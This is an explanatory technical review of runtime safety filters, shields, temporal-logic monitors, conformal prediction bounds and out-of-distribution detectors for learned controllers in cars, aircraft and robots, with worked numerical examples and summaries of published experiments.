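A predictive safety filter does without a map of the safe states. At each step it searches for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N that keeps the plant safe and ends somewhere it can stay safe indefinitely. Among all such plans, it prefers the one whose first command is closest to the proposal:

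minimise (u₀ − u_L)² subject to xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, uₖ), every xₖ safe, and the last state in a known safe set

The filter applies u₀ and repeats the search in the next cycle. If a search fails, the rest of the previous plan is still safe, for the same reason that stored plans are safe in Black-Box Simplex. Black-Box Simplex only accepts or rejects a plan it is given, whereas a predictive filter searches for a plan that stays close to the learned controller's command. The existence of a plan replaces h ≥ 0 as the condition for safety.

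In the braking car example, the filter allows the first acceleration. In the second cycle, with 27.99 m left at 20.2 m/s, it reduces the acceleration from 2 to 1.8 m/s². This leaves the car exactly enough room to stop, so the car must then brake fully. Unlike a barrier with a small α, this filter interferes only at the edge of the safe set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems that starts from a known safe set and adds a single setting for how aggressively it intervenes.

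Searching for a whole plan within a control cycle can take too long, so some filters simulate one fixed backup instead, as Auto GCAS does. Oh and colleagues used such a filter on their simulated car. It simulated the proposed command followed by a learned evasive policy, and allowed the command only if the car came to a safe stop. During training, no violations occurred with this filter in either of two tasks, each repeated with five random seeds, while some occurred with the filter that relied on the learned V. Both filters used a neural network as the evasive policy, but the simulation catches the network's mistakes before the command is carried out, like the plan check in Black-Box Simplex.

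*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs of this family by the states in which each leaves the learned controller's commands unchanged. Safety alone can be too weak a requirement. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a guarantee that the system settles towards a target, and demonstrates it on a driver-assistance task in which the car has to follow a reference path.

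### Shields and safety games

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes from a finite model and a formal specification. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The program treats the model as a game in which the agent chooses commands and the environment chooses everything else. According to *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), a state is safe if the agent has a strategy that keeps the run in safe states whatever the environment does.

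A car-following game with three states is small enough to solve by hand. The car is Far from the vehicle ahead, Near it, or Crashed. The car can drive or brake, and the vehicle ahead can keep going or slow down.

| State | Command | Vehicle ahead keeps going | Vehicle ahead slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | drive | Far | Near |
| Far | brake | Far | Far |
| Near | drive | Near | Crashed |
| Near | brake | Far | Near |

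Begin with every state that is not itself a violation, W₀ = {Far, Near}. Then keep only those states that have a command whose every outcome lies in W₀:

- Far stays, because both of its commands lead to Far or Near.
- Near stays because of braking. Driving could end in a crash.

Nothing has dropped out, so the game is solved. The shield allows both commands in Far and only braking in Near.

Now suppose the road is icy, so that braking in Near leads to Crashed if the vehicle ahead slows. Near no longer has a command that is certain to work, so it drops out, leaving W₁ = {Far}. Driving in Far could lead to Near, so Far must be checked again. It stays in the set because braking there is still safe, and W₂ = W₁. The most permissive shield that guarantees safety on ice therefore never lets the car drive, even in Far, two moves before any crash could happen.

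A shield can either give the agent a list of safe commands to choose from (a pre-shield) or replace an unsafe command after the agent chooses it (a post-shield). *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes both types and explains that a shield's specification can cover sequences of events, for example by requiring a second signal to rise within five steps of the first.

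#### Accepting some risk

If no useful command is certain to be safe, a probabilistic shield allows those that are likely enough to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Jansen and colleagues that calculates, for each command, the probability that the run will satisfy the specification, and blocks the command if that probability is below a threshold.

Suppose the vehicle ahead on the icy road slows with probability 0.1 at each step. Driving in Far leads to Near with probability 0.1, and braking in Near leads to a crash with probability 0.1. If the agent drives in Far and then acts as safely as possible, the chance of a crash is 0.01, so driving in Far has a safety value of 0.99. In Near, braking has a safety value of 0.9 and driving has 0.81.

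A threshold of 0.98 would let the car drive in Far but block both commands in Near. A relative threshold avoids this by comparing each command with the safest one available. Neither kind of threshold limits the risk of a whole journey. An agent that drives in Far 100 times and always brakes in Near crashes with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

#### Larger and continuous models

A shield computed in advance must cover every state the system can reach, and the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. One remedy is to look only a limited number of steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues report that Giacobbe and colleagues did this for 31 Atari games with 43 safety properties, and that the resulting agents were the safest available for those games at the time. Another remedy is to analyse only the next few steps while the agent is running. This has no guaranteed limit on computing time,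 so it suits systems that can safely wait for an answer, unlike a car travelling at 20 m/s.

Distances and speeds are continuous, so a shield for a physical system needs a finite approximation. One method divides the states into cells and judges each cell by its worst corner. For example, a cell might cover distances from 30 to 35 m and speeds from 20 to 25 m/s. At the worst corner, a car has 30 m but needs 39 m to stop from 25 m/s, so the shield rejects the whole cell, even though a car at 35 m and 20 m/s needs only 25 m. Smaller cells rule out fewer safe states, but more of them are needed. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete modes, no algorithm can compute the most permissive shield in every case.

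Some methods avoid cells by restricting the agent's choices. Perkins and Barto, in work that Könighofer and colleagues survey, let the agent switch only among control laws known to be safe in any order. Fulton and Platzer filter commands with a monitor they proved correct. If the environment no longer meets the proof's assumptions, the agent may depart from the proven strategy, and training can reward it for returning to conditions the model describes.

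### When the model is wrong

Like Simplex, all these filters depend on an accurate model. If the road is icy, for example, a shield computed for the dry game still lets the car drive in Far and reach Near, where no command is certain to prevent a crash.

On the wet road from the Simplex example, the brakes deliver 6 m/s², but the barrier filter's h still assumes 8 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop. With α = 5, the filter starts to slow the car 29 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 9 m/s. With α = 1, the filter starts at 45 m, which is early enough for the car to stop. The car still hits the obstacle at a little over 2 m/s, because the filter brakes gently at first and relies on stronger braking later. A smaller α reduces the impact speed here, but h still needs the correct braking limit.

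Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, study the effect of small errors in the equations of motion. If the barrier condition also holds outside the safe set, it drives a system that has left the set back towards the boundary. This helps when the violation can be undone, as when a robot moves slightly too close to a person, but not when it is irreversible, as in a car crash.

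An engineer could design for the worst case by setting h = d − v²/12, which assumes braking on a wet road. At 30 m and 20 m/s, h is then −3.3, and with α = 1 the filter requires braking at 7 m/s². This is possible on a dry road but not on a wet one, where the quadratic program has no solution. Gadipudi and colleagues handle such cases by letting their filter violate the condition at a penalty, so it always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe.

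Weekly and Bayen recompute the safe set whenever the model changes, because the guarantee from an old set may no longer hold. Their solver can do this between commands, 100 times a second, but the new conditions still have to be measured. If the model isn't updated when the road gets wet, the solver will keep computing the safe set for a dry road.

### How filters affect training

Filters are appealing during training because a learning agent tries many unsafe commands, but the agent may learn to rely on the filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to test whether this happens. They compared several types of filter and ways of training with them, using two learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each combination. The agents learned to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in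 two or three dimensions. After training, each agent was tested 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

Agents trained with a backup controller sometimes came to depend on it. In one set of two-dimensional docking runs, where the backup simulated its own manoeuvres, agents docked in 92% of tests with the backup and 34% without it. A small penalty for each intervention during training changed these figures to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the backup (89%) and without it (92%). On the pendulum, agents trained on their own commands also did about equally well with and without the backup, whether or not interventions were penalised. Other agents learned from the backup's corrections as if they had chosen those commands themselves. With one of the two learning algorithms, these agents kept the pendulum within its limits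 for all 200 steps when the backup was on, but for only about 65 steps on average when it was off.

Agents can dock successfully in most tests and still behave unsafely without the backup. With a different backup, which used a predefined safe set, agents trained without the penalty docked in 85% of tests with the backup and 83% without it. But tests without the backup lasted only 230 steps on average, and the agents broke the speed limits about 155 times per test. Agents trained with the penalty took about 700 steps, docked in 89% of tests and broke the limits about once.

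Overall, training was most reliable with a penalty for violations and no filter. This is an option in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Among the filters, Simplex switching with a predefined safe set worked best. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that because Simplex intervenes at the last moment, the agent sees more varied situations than with a filter that steers it away from the boundary early.

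Gadipudi and colleagues found a more extreme case. They trained three simulated robots to cross paths among four obstacles while a barrier filter corrected their commands. When tested without the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of runs, though they all still reached their goals. During training, the filter had turned many different unsafe commands into the same safe one, so the learning algorithm received good results for unsafe commands. The filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contained almost none.

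#### Keeping the filter

Dependence on the filter matters less if the filter is always present. Oh and colleagues prove that a filter does not reduce final performance if it changes every unsafe command into a safe one and leaves every safe command alone. The agent can still behave in any safe way, and whatever it proposes has a safe effect, so the best policy under the filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The theorem does not address how quickly the agent learns, and it requires the same filter to stay in place during operation. It does not cover a barrier filter with α = 1, which blocks many safe commands.

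In their tests, a simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars or follow a circle as fast as possible inside a walled square. Agents trained with either the simulating filter or the learned-V filter did at least as well as agents trained without one. On the circle, the simulating filter led to faster learning and higher reward, probably because the agents spent less time hitting the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise found that shielded agents always performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and usually learned better.

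Recent work also supports training with the filter that will be used in operation. In *FAITH* (2026), a study of learned filters for systems with many variables, reward fell when agents trained without the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same filter in training and operation, so that the policy learns tactics that rarely trigger it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to choose how long to hold each command, since longer intervals reduce communication. Removing the override and its penalty cut the average interval on a cart-balancing task from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds.

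A filter may be unavailable when it is most needed. Auto GCAS, for example, turns itself off when a subsystem it relies on fails. A learned controller that depends on such a filter would lose its protection during a fault, which is a good reason to test the controller without the filter as well.

#### Teaching the controller what the filter knows

Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to remove the filter after training because its computation time grows with the size of the team. Each pair of robots adds a constraint, so three robots have 3 constraints and twenty have 190. Solving the joint program took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the control cycle. The filter also needs every robot's state and proposed command in one place.

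Their method trains the policy on the safe commands the robots carried out instead of the commands the policy originally produced. It also generates artificial near-collisions, runs the filter on them, and trains the policy to copy the filter's output. After this training, robots that sensed only nearby objects had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test runs without a filter. By the calculation used for road deaths, the true rate could still be as high as about one collision in 600 runs. Without the artificial near-collisions, the robots collided in 8% of runs in the hardest setting.

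The policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot, regardless of team size. Policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but 3.3% of runs with teams of twenty and random starts and goals had a collision. In 17 of 18 flights with small real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

The method also comes with a proof that if the unfiltered policy never violates the barrier condition by more than ν, h never falls below −ν/α, however long the run lasts. With α = 1, a policy that lets h fall at most 0.1 m/s too fast can intrude at most 10 cm into the safety margin. The proof applies to robots whose commands set their velocity directly. For robots that have to accelerate and brake, as the car does, the bound has an extra error term that can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on test results for these robots.

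## Monitors that check behaviour against a specification

Backup controllers and safety filters keep the plant inside a set of states. Many requirements are awkward to express as a set of states because they concern the order and timing of events. For example, the requirement "a car that drifts from the middle of its lane must be back within five seconds" does not forbid any single position. A monitor can check this requirement while the car drives, but someone must first write it in a language with an exact meaning.

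### Requirements as formulas

Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic, a language for writing specifications, in 2004. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a function of the state x. For "the gap is at least 2 m", h is d − 2, where d is the gap in metres. Engineers join these statements with "not", "and" and "or", and add operators for time. G[0,10] means "always during the next 10 seconds", and F[0,10] means "eventually within 10 seconds". Both can be built from a third operator, "until", which requires one statement to hold until another becomes true.

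A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, and the robustness value says by how much. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the standard rules, which lead to these:

| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x) at that moment |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
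| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A during a period | the smallest value of A in the period |
| eventually A within a period | the largest value of A in the period |

In the run where the Simplex module let the car accelerate once and then braked, the car stopped 2.49 m from the obstacle, its smallest gap. For the requirement "always keep a gap of at least 2 m", the robustness of the run is the smallest value of d − 2, where d is the gap in metres, so it is 0.49. The run would still satisfy the requirement if every gap had been 0.49 m smaller. If the car had stopped at 1.8 m, the robustness would be −0.2.

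For "the speed falls to 1 m/s or less within 3 seconds", the robustness is the largest value of 1 − v in that time. The car stops after about 2.6 seconds, so the robustness is 1. If the deadline is 2 seconds, the car is still moving at 5 m/s then, and the robustness is −4. In Mountain Car, the robustness is the farthest position reached before step 110, minus 0.45. A car that gets no farther than 0.30 has a robustness of −0.15.

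When a formula mixes units, the size of the number can depend on which units the engineers choose. Joining the gap requirement and the 3-second speed requirement with "and" gives 0.49, the smaller of 0.49 m and 1 m/s. If the engineers measured gaps in centimetres, the two values would be 49 and 1, and the result would be 1. Changing the units does not change the sign.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

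A monitor has access only to the part of a run that has happened so far. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use three verdicts. The requirement is satisfied if every possible continuation satisfies it, violated if every continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise. Their monitor is a finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads each observation. Once it reaches "satisfied" or "violated", it stays there because no later observation can change the verdict.

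| Requirement | When a monitor can report "satisfied" | When it can report "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep a 2 m gap | never | when the gap falls below 2 m |
| Keep a 2 m gap for the next 10 s | after 10 s | when the gap falls below 2 m |
| Reach the hilltop eventually | on arrival | never |
| Reach the hilltop before step 110 | on arrival | when the deadline passes |
| Every request is eventually followed by a grant | never | never |
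| Every request is followed by a grant within 5 time units | never | 5 time units after an unanswered request |

The example of requests and grants comes from *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026). Without a deadline, no finite part of a run can show whether every request is granted, because a waiting request may still be granted and a later one may go unanswered. As in Mountain Car, a deadline makes violations detectable, but a monitor can still never report that this requirement is satisfied.

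For metric temporal logic, a related language about timed events, Amara and colleagues call a formula monitorable if some monitor can detect all its violations or all its satisfactions. A monitor can detect every violation if each "until" without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations. "Always" means "not eventually not", so the "until" it contains stands under one negation and meets the condition. In the request example, the "eventually" stands under two negations and does not meet it. Adding the deadline fixes this, because the condition applies only to operators without a time limit. The first work on monitorability for timed logics dates from 2025. Amara and colleagues also show how to translate formulas into monitors automatically, so an engineer no longer has to program each check by hand.

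The verdict "violated" comes too late to prevent the violation, and the robustness of the run so far may give little warning. For the braking car, robustness is still 25.99 at 0.1 seconds, although the car will end with only 0.49 m to spare even if it brakes fully from that moment. Abate and colleagues therefore run their monitor on simulated future states, which leaves time for a backup controller to take over.

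### R2U2 on a taxiing aircraft

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, and Unobtrusive Unit) is an onboard monitor that checks temporal-logic formulas against a vehicle's signals. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that it runs on reconfigurable chips and that engineers have integrated it into an aircraft. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 version written in Rust for embedded systems.

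*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applies R2U2 in a flight simulator to a camera-based taxiing task like the one Cofer's team used. The neural network estimated how far the aircraft was from the centre line and how far its heading was off. A violation can trigger a switch to a fallback. R2U2 typically updates its verdicts once or ten times a second, and at the slower rate a car moving at 20 m/s would travel 20 m between updates.

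Some of the formulas allow brief errors. One allows heading estimates beyond 10° if they last less than two seconds, and another allows at most three such outliers in 20 seconds. The specification also sets a deadline for getting most of the way down the runway.

Writing the formulas is harder than it looks. He and colleagues describe one as raising an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than 10 seconds:

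G((|he| > 10°) U[0,9] (|he| ≤ 8°))

where he is the heading error and U means "until". As printed, the formula requires the error to stay above 10° until it is at most 8°. Suppose successive readings are 11°, 9° and 7°, one second apart. The reading of 9° violates the formula, although the error was gone within two seconds. A steady error of 9° violates it too. The formula G F[0,10](|he| ≤ 10°), which requires the error to return to 10° or less within 10 seconds every time, is closer to the description. R2U2 would check either formula faithfully, so someone has to test the formula itself on example runs.

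Whether a run passes also depends on the limits in the formula. Almost no simulated runs passed with a limit of 30 feet from the centre line, about half passed with 40 feet, and all passed with 50 feet. The study by He and colleagues is evidence that R2U2 can run such checks on a learned component, but it leaves open how accurate the alarms are because they give no counts of false alarms or missed violations.

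### Forecasting the rest of the run

Ordinary monitoring uses only what has happened so far, while predictive monitoring adds a forecast so that an alarm can come before the violation. One approach is to train a classifier to predict directly whether the current state could lead to an unsafe one within a given time. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) reports accuracies of 99.25% to 99.98% on six simulated benchmarks, using the best classifier for each. The rate of false negatives, which are dangerous states that the classifier labels safe, was between 0 and 0.0033. The researchers reduced these errors by searching for them and retraining on them, and by shifting the decision threshold to accept more false alarms.

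Later work, called Neural Predictive Monitoring, added a second component that flags predictions likely to be wrong. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) extends this to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

A classifier of this kind must be retrained for each new safety requirement. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) instead trained a neural network to forecast the system's states. They append the forecast to the observed part of the run and compute the robustness of the whole run, so the same network works for any formula whose time limits fall within the period it forecasts. The method must also allow for errors in the forecast.

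### Bounding the forecast error

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a bound on the next one. It needs runs that played no part in training the forecaster. With 99 such runs and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Stop each run at the same moment, forecast the rest, and subtract the true robustness from the forecast robustness. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.
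2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. For k errors and a miss rate δ, compute the rank p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here p = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95.
4. Take the 95th smallest error as the bound C. In operation, report the run as safe only if its forecast robustness is greater than C.

This works because, if the new run is like the 99 past ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are ordered from smallest to largest. It exceeds C only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. This probability holds even if the forecaster is poor, but the errors are then large and the monitor rarely reports a run as safe. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 past errors, since with fewer the formula gives a rank greater than the number of errors.

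Suppose the forecast for the braking car has a smallest gap of 2.49 m, and therefore a robustness of 0.49. If C is 0.3, the worst-case robustness is 0.19, and the monitor reports the run as safe. If C is 0.6, the worst-case robustness is −0.11, and the monitor raises an alarm even though the forecast satisfies the requirement. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which a negative worst-case robustness triggers a safety override.

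The 5% applies to all runs, including those the monitor does not report as safe. If the monitor reports only 20 runs in 100 as safe, as many as 5 of those 20 could violate the requirement without breaking the guarantee. The 5% also applies to a check at one chosen moment, whereas a monitor on the braking car would check every 0.1 seconds and have many chances to be wrong. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) handles repeated forecasts by recording the worst error at any time in each past run, which makes the bound larger.

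A bound that holds on average can also fail often in a rare but dangerous case. If 90% of cars go straight and the bound always holds for them, it still holds in 95% of runs overall when it fails for half of the cars that turn. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts the forecasts by manoeuvre and calibrates each group separately. This also avoids one very wide interval that covers both a safe turn and an unsafe drive straight ahead. In four case studies, the resulting intervals were substantially tighter than those from methods that ignore the manoeuvre.

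### How well it worked

Lindemann and colleagues first tested their monitor on a simulated F-16 carrying out a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. The requirement was to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 runs for calibration and 100 for testing. The 95% bound held in 96 of the test runs, and the monitor never classified an unsafe run as safe.

They then tested it on two learned controllers that steered a simulated car through a long left turn. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function learned from expert demonstrations. The first requirement limited the car's distance from the middle of the lane to 2.25 after the first ten seconds. The second required a car more than 1.25 from the middle to return to within that distance in five seconds and stay there for another five. They used 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs for each controller.

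| Controller | Requirement | Test runs in which the bound held | Unsafe runs reported as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | stay in lane | 95 | 1 |
| Learned barrier | stay in lane | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation | recover in time | 98 | 1 |
| Learned barrier | recover in time | 92 | 2 |

The 92 is below the target of 95, but chance alone would produce a result that low in about one in eight tests of this size.

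The low number of missed violations is encouraging, though a monitor that never reported any run as safe would also have scored zero in the last column. Lindemann and colleagues do not report how many safe runs their monitor failed to clear, which readers would need to know to judge whether it is useful. They also do not give computation times, though each check requires only a forecast, a calculation of its robustness and one comparison. False alarms are even harder to count in operation, because once an alarm brings in the backup controller, nobody sees how the run would have ended without it.

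Lindemann and colleagues also tried bounding each future state separately and then computing the worst robustness within those bounds. This can show which part of a formula is at risk, though not which decision put it at risk. It is more conservative and needs far more data. Keeping the total miss rate at 5% over 200 future steps means limiting each step to 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The researchers had enough runs for the F-16 but not for the car.

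### When the new run is not like the old ones

The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that the probability of seeing the past errors and the new one is the same whatever order they come in. Independent runs of the same system in the same conditions meet this assumption, but a distribution shift, such as snow after calibration on dry roads, breaks it.

If engineers can put a limit on how much the new conditions differ, they can enlarge the bound to compensate. Suppose no event is more than 2 percentage points more or less likely on the road than in the simulator. Calibrating for a 3% miss rate then gives at most 5% on the road, and with 99 errors the bound becomes the 97th smallest. If the difference could be 5 points, no finite bound would be enough. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), Zhao and colleagues use this approach,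 with a more general measure of difference, to monitor simulated drone swarms. In an experiment with an 80% target, only the enlarged bound held often enough. But they acknowledge that the true difference is often not known exactly, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that the difficulty of estimating such quantities has held back practical use.

A controller can also break exchangeability by responding to the monitor. Suppose engineers record 99 drives past pedestrians with a car that never slows down, and the pedestrians wait. The forecaster learns that pedestrians wait, and its errors are small. The engineers then install a new controller that slows the car whenever the bound leaves too little room. Pedestrians see the car slowing and step into the road. The new forecast error comes from someone who did not wait, so it may well be larger than all 99 old ones. Recording new drives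 changes the bound, which changes how the car drives and, in turn, what the pedestrians do. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) treats this as a general problem of predictions that influence what they predict. Even with nobody else on the road, a new controller can bring the car into states that the old recordings rarely contain, as *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) points out.

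*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a simulation with one car and one pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but the forecaster did not account for this reaction. A bound calibrated only once was supposed to hold in 90% of runs but held in almost none. Recalibrating after every change of controller also failed in the early rounds, because each bound was based on the pedestrian's response to the previous controller. Since the pedestrian was moving away, a failed forecast did not necessarily lead to a collision.

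They add a term to each new bound to cover the largest change that the new controller could cause in the pedestrian's path. With this term, the bound held as often as intended and shrank over successive rounds from a cautious starting value. Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly until the controller and the other agents stop changing in response to each other, and they prove that this happens if the reactions are weak enough.

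How much other agents react to a change in the controller can vary a great deal. In a second simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a drone flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions together. The other drones reacted so little to changes in its controller that even the methods without the extra term caused no collisions, and recalibration alone, which had failed with the pedestrian, did not fail here.

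## Monitors that detect when a learned component is unreliable

All the checks described so far rely on an estimate of the state, so they can fail when a learned perception component gets that estimate wrong, as in the braking car example. A fixed safety allowance helps only if engineers know in advance how large the error can get, which is hard for conditions that were not in the network's training data.

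A second sensor can expose such an error, as satellite positioning did for Cofer's taxiing aircraft. But Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. For those tasks, engineers have to look for signs of trouble in the network's inputs, its internal activations (the values its neurons take while processing an input), or its confidence.

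### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data. Inductive conformal anomaly detection does this by ranking, much as conformal prediction ranks forecast errors. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a version for camera images at Vanderbilt University:

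1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so the reconstruction error can serve as a strangeness score.
2. Compute this score for a separate set of calibration images from the same conditions.
3. In operation, score each new image and compute its p-value, the fraction of calibration images that are at least as strange.

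If 102 of 2,040 calibration images are at least as strange as the new one, the p-value is 0.05. If conditions have not changed, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.01 would therefore raise false alarms on about 1% of ordinary frames, or about one every five seconds at 20 frames per second.

The detector avoids this by multiplying evidence from N p-values:

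M = e·p₁^(e−1) × e·p₂^(e−1) × … × e·p_N^(e−1)

where e is a number between 0 and 1. With e = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. When p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages exactly 1, so M has no tendency to grow. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it by almost ten million. Cai and Koutsoukos average M over all values of e, so nobody has to choose one.

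This calculation assumes independent p-values, but successive video frames are nearly identical. One version of the detector therefore generates N slightly different reconstructions of the current frame and computes a p-value for each. The other replaces the autoencoder with a network that maps familiar images close to a single point, uses the distance from that point as the score, and combines the p-values from the last N frames. Neither version makes the p-values fully independent, since the reconstructions all come from one frame and neighbouring frames show the same scene, so the alarm thresholds have to come from experiments.

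The reconstruction version also keeps a running total S, which it updates at every frame:

S⁺ = max(0, S + log M − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. In one setting, δ was 6 and the threshold was 156. A steady log M of 20 would then add 14 to S per frame and trigger an alarm after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds. After a brief disturbance, S would instead fall back toward zero.

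### Emergency braking in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both versions on a simulated car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning chose the braking force. The training images had rain settings from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100, and under those conditions the distance error averaged 0.56 m. In 92 of 200 test drives, the rain rose above 20. The rain affected only the camera images, not tyre grip. In one of these drives the distance error reached almost 11 m, and the car crashed.

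Depending on the settings, the detectors raised false alarms in zero to two of the 108 ordinary drives and missed none of the 92 rainy ones. The average delay after the rain passed 20 was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.0 seconds. A car at 25 m/s covers 15 to 26 m in that time.

These results probably overstate the monitors' performance somewhat. The researchers searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, and they don't mention using separate drives for that search. They also stopped each simulation at the alarm, so the experiment does not show how many crashes a backup controller would have prevented. Computing time also limits the choice of settings. A new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. The distance version took about 2 milliseconds per frame, while the reconstruction version took 37 with ten reconstructions and 75 with twenty.

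In one ordinary drive, M rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. In the slides *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos suggests weighting the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that influence the network's output. A strange sign would then add little to the weighted error if it had no effect on the distance estimate.

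### Activations and confidence

A monitor can also check neuron values inside the network. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) defines a range monitor, which records the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a layer during training. The monitor raises an alarm when a new input pushes a neuron outside its range.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that treats each neuron as on or off and stores the patterns that occurred in training. Suppose a layer has four neurons and training produced the patterns 1100 and 1010. The new pattern 1110 would trigger an alarm unless the engineers allow a difference of one neuron. The method can store patterns for about 200 neurons, so in larger layers it monitors only the neurons that matter most for the output.

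*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that such methods leave open which layer to watch and what to do about familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses the second problem by leaving those inputs out when building the monitor. One of the paper's image classifiers got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, but even a few outliers can greatly widen a range monitor's ranges. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors that a range monitor caught from 75% to 77%.

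*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which tests whether the internal features that the network normally relies on for its prediction are present. These features can be absent even when the image looks ordinary and the network gives a confident answer.

Confidence monitors measure how much a learned component's answer varies across repeated runs or across several networks. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared two ways of measuring this variation on simulated lane-keeping cars. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with different neurons switched off at random. A deep ensemble runs several networks that started training from different random weights. If five networks estimate the distance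 to an obstacle as 29, 30, 30, 31 and 30 m, the estimate is probably sound, whereas a spread of 25, 30, 38, 44 and 52 m suggests it is unreliable. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

The test set contained more than 250 failures, some caused by snow or darkness and others by deliberately damaged networks. Both confidence methods caught 6 to 15% more failures than two existing monitors, one based on an autoencoder and one on maps of the network's attention. Deep ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms. Damaged networks are hard for an input monitor to detect because they can fail on a familiar sunny road, where the input looks normal.

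### Unusual but safe, familiar but wrong

An alarm about an unusual input is useful only if unusual inputs tend to be dangerous. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their detectors on lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The detectors flagged the attack in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69.

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) found the same in a simpler system. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the motion differed greatly from the training data while the robustness value stayed high. Feedback helps here because the controller can correct a slightly wrong push at the next step.

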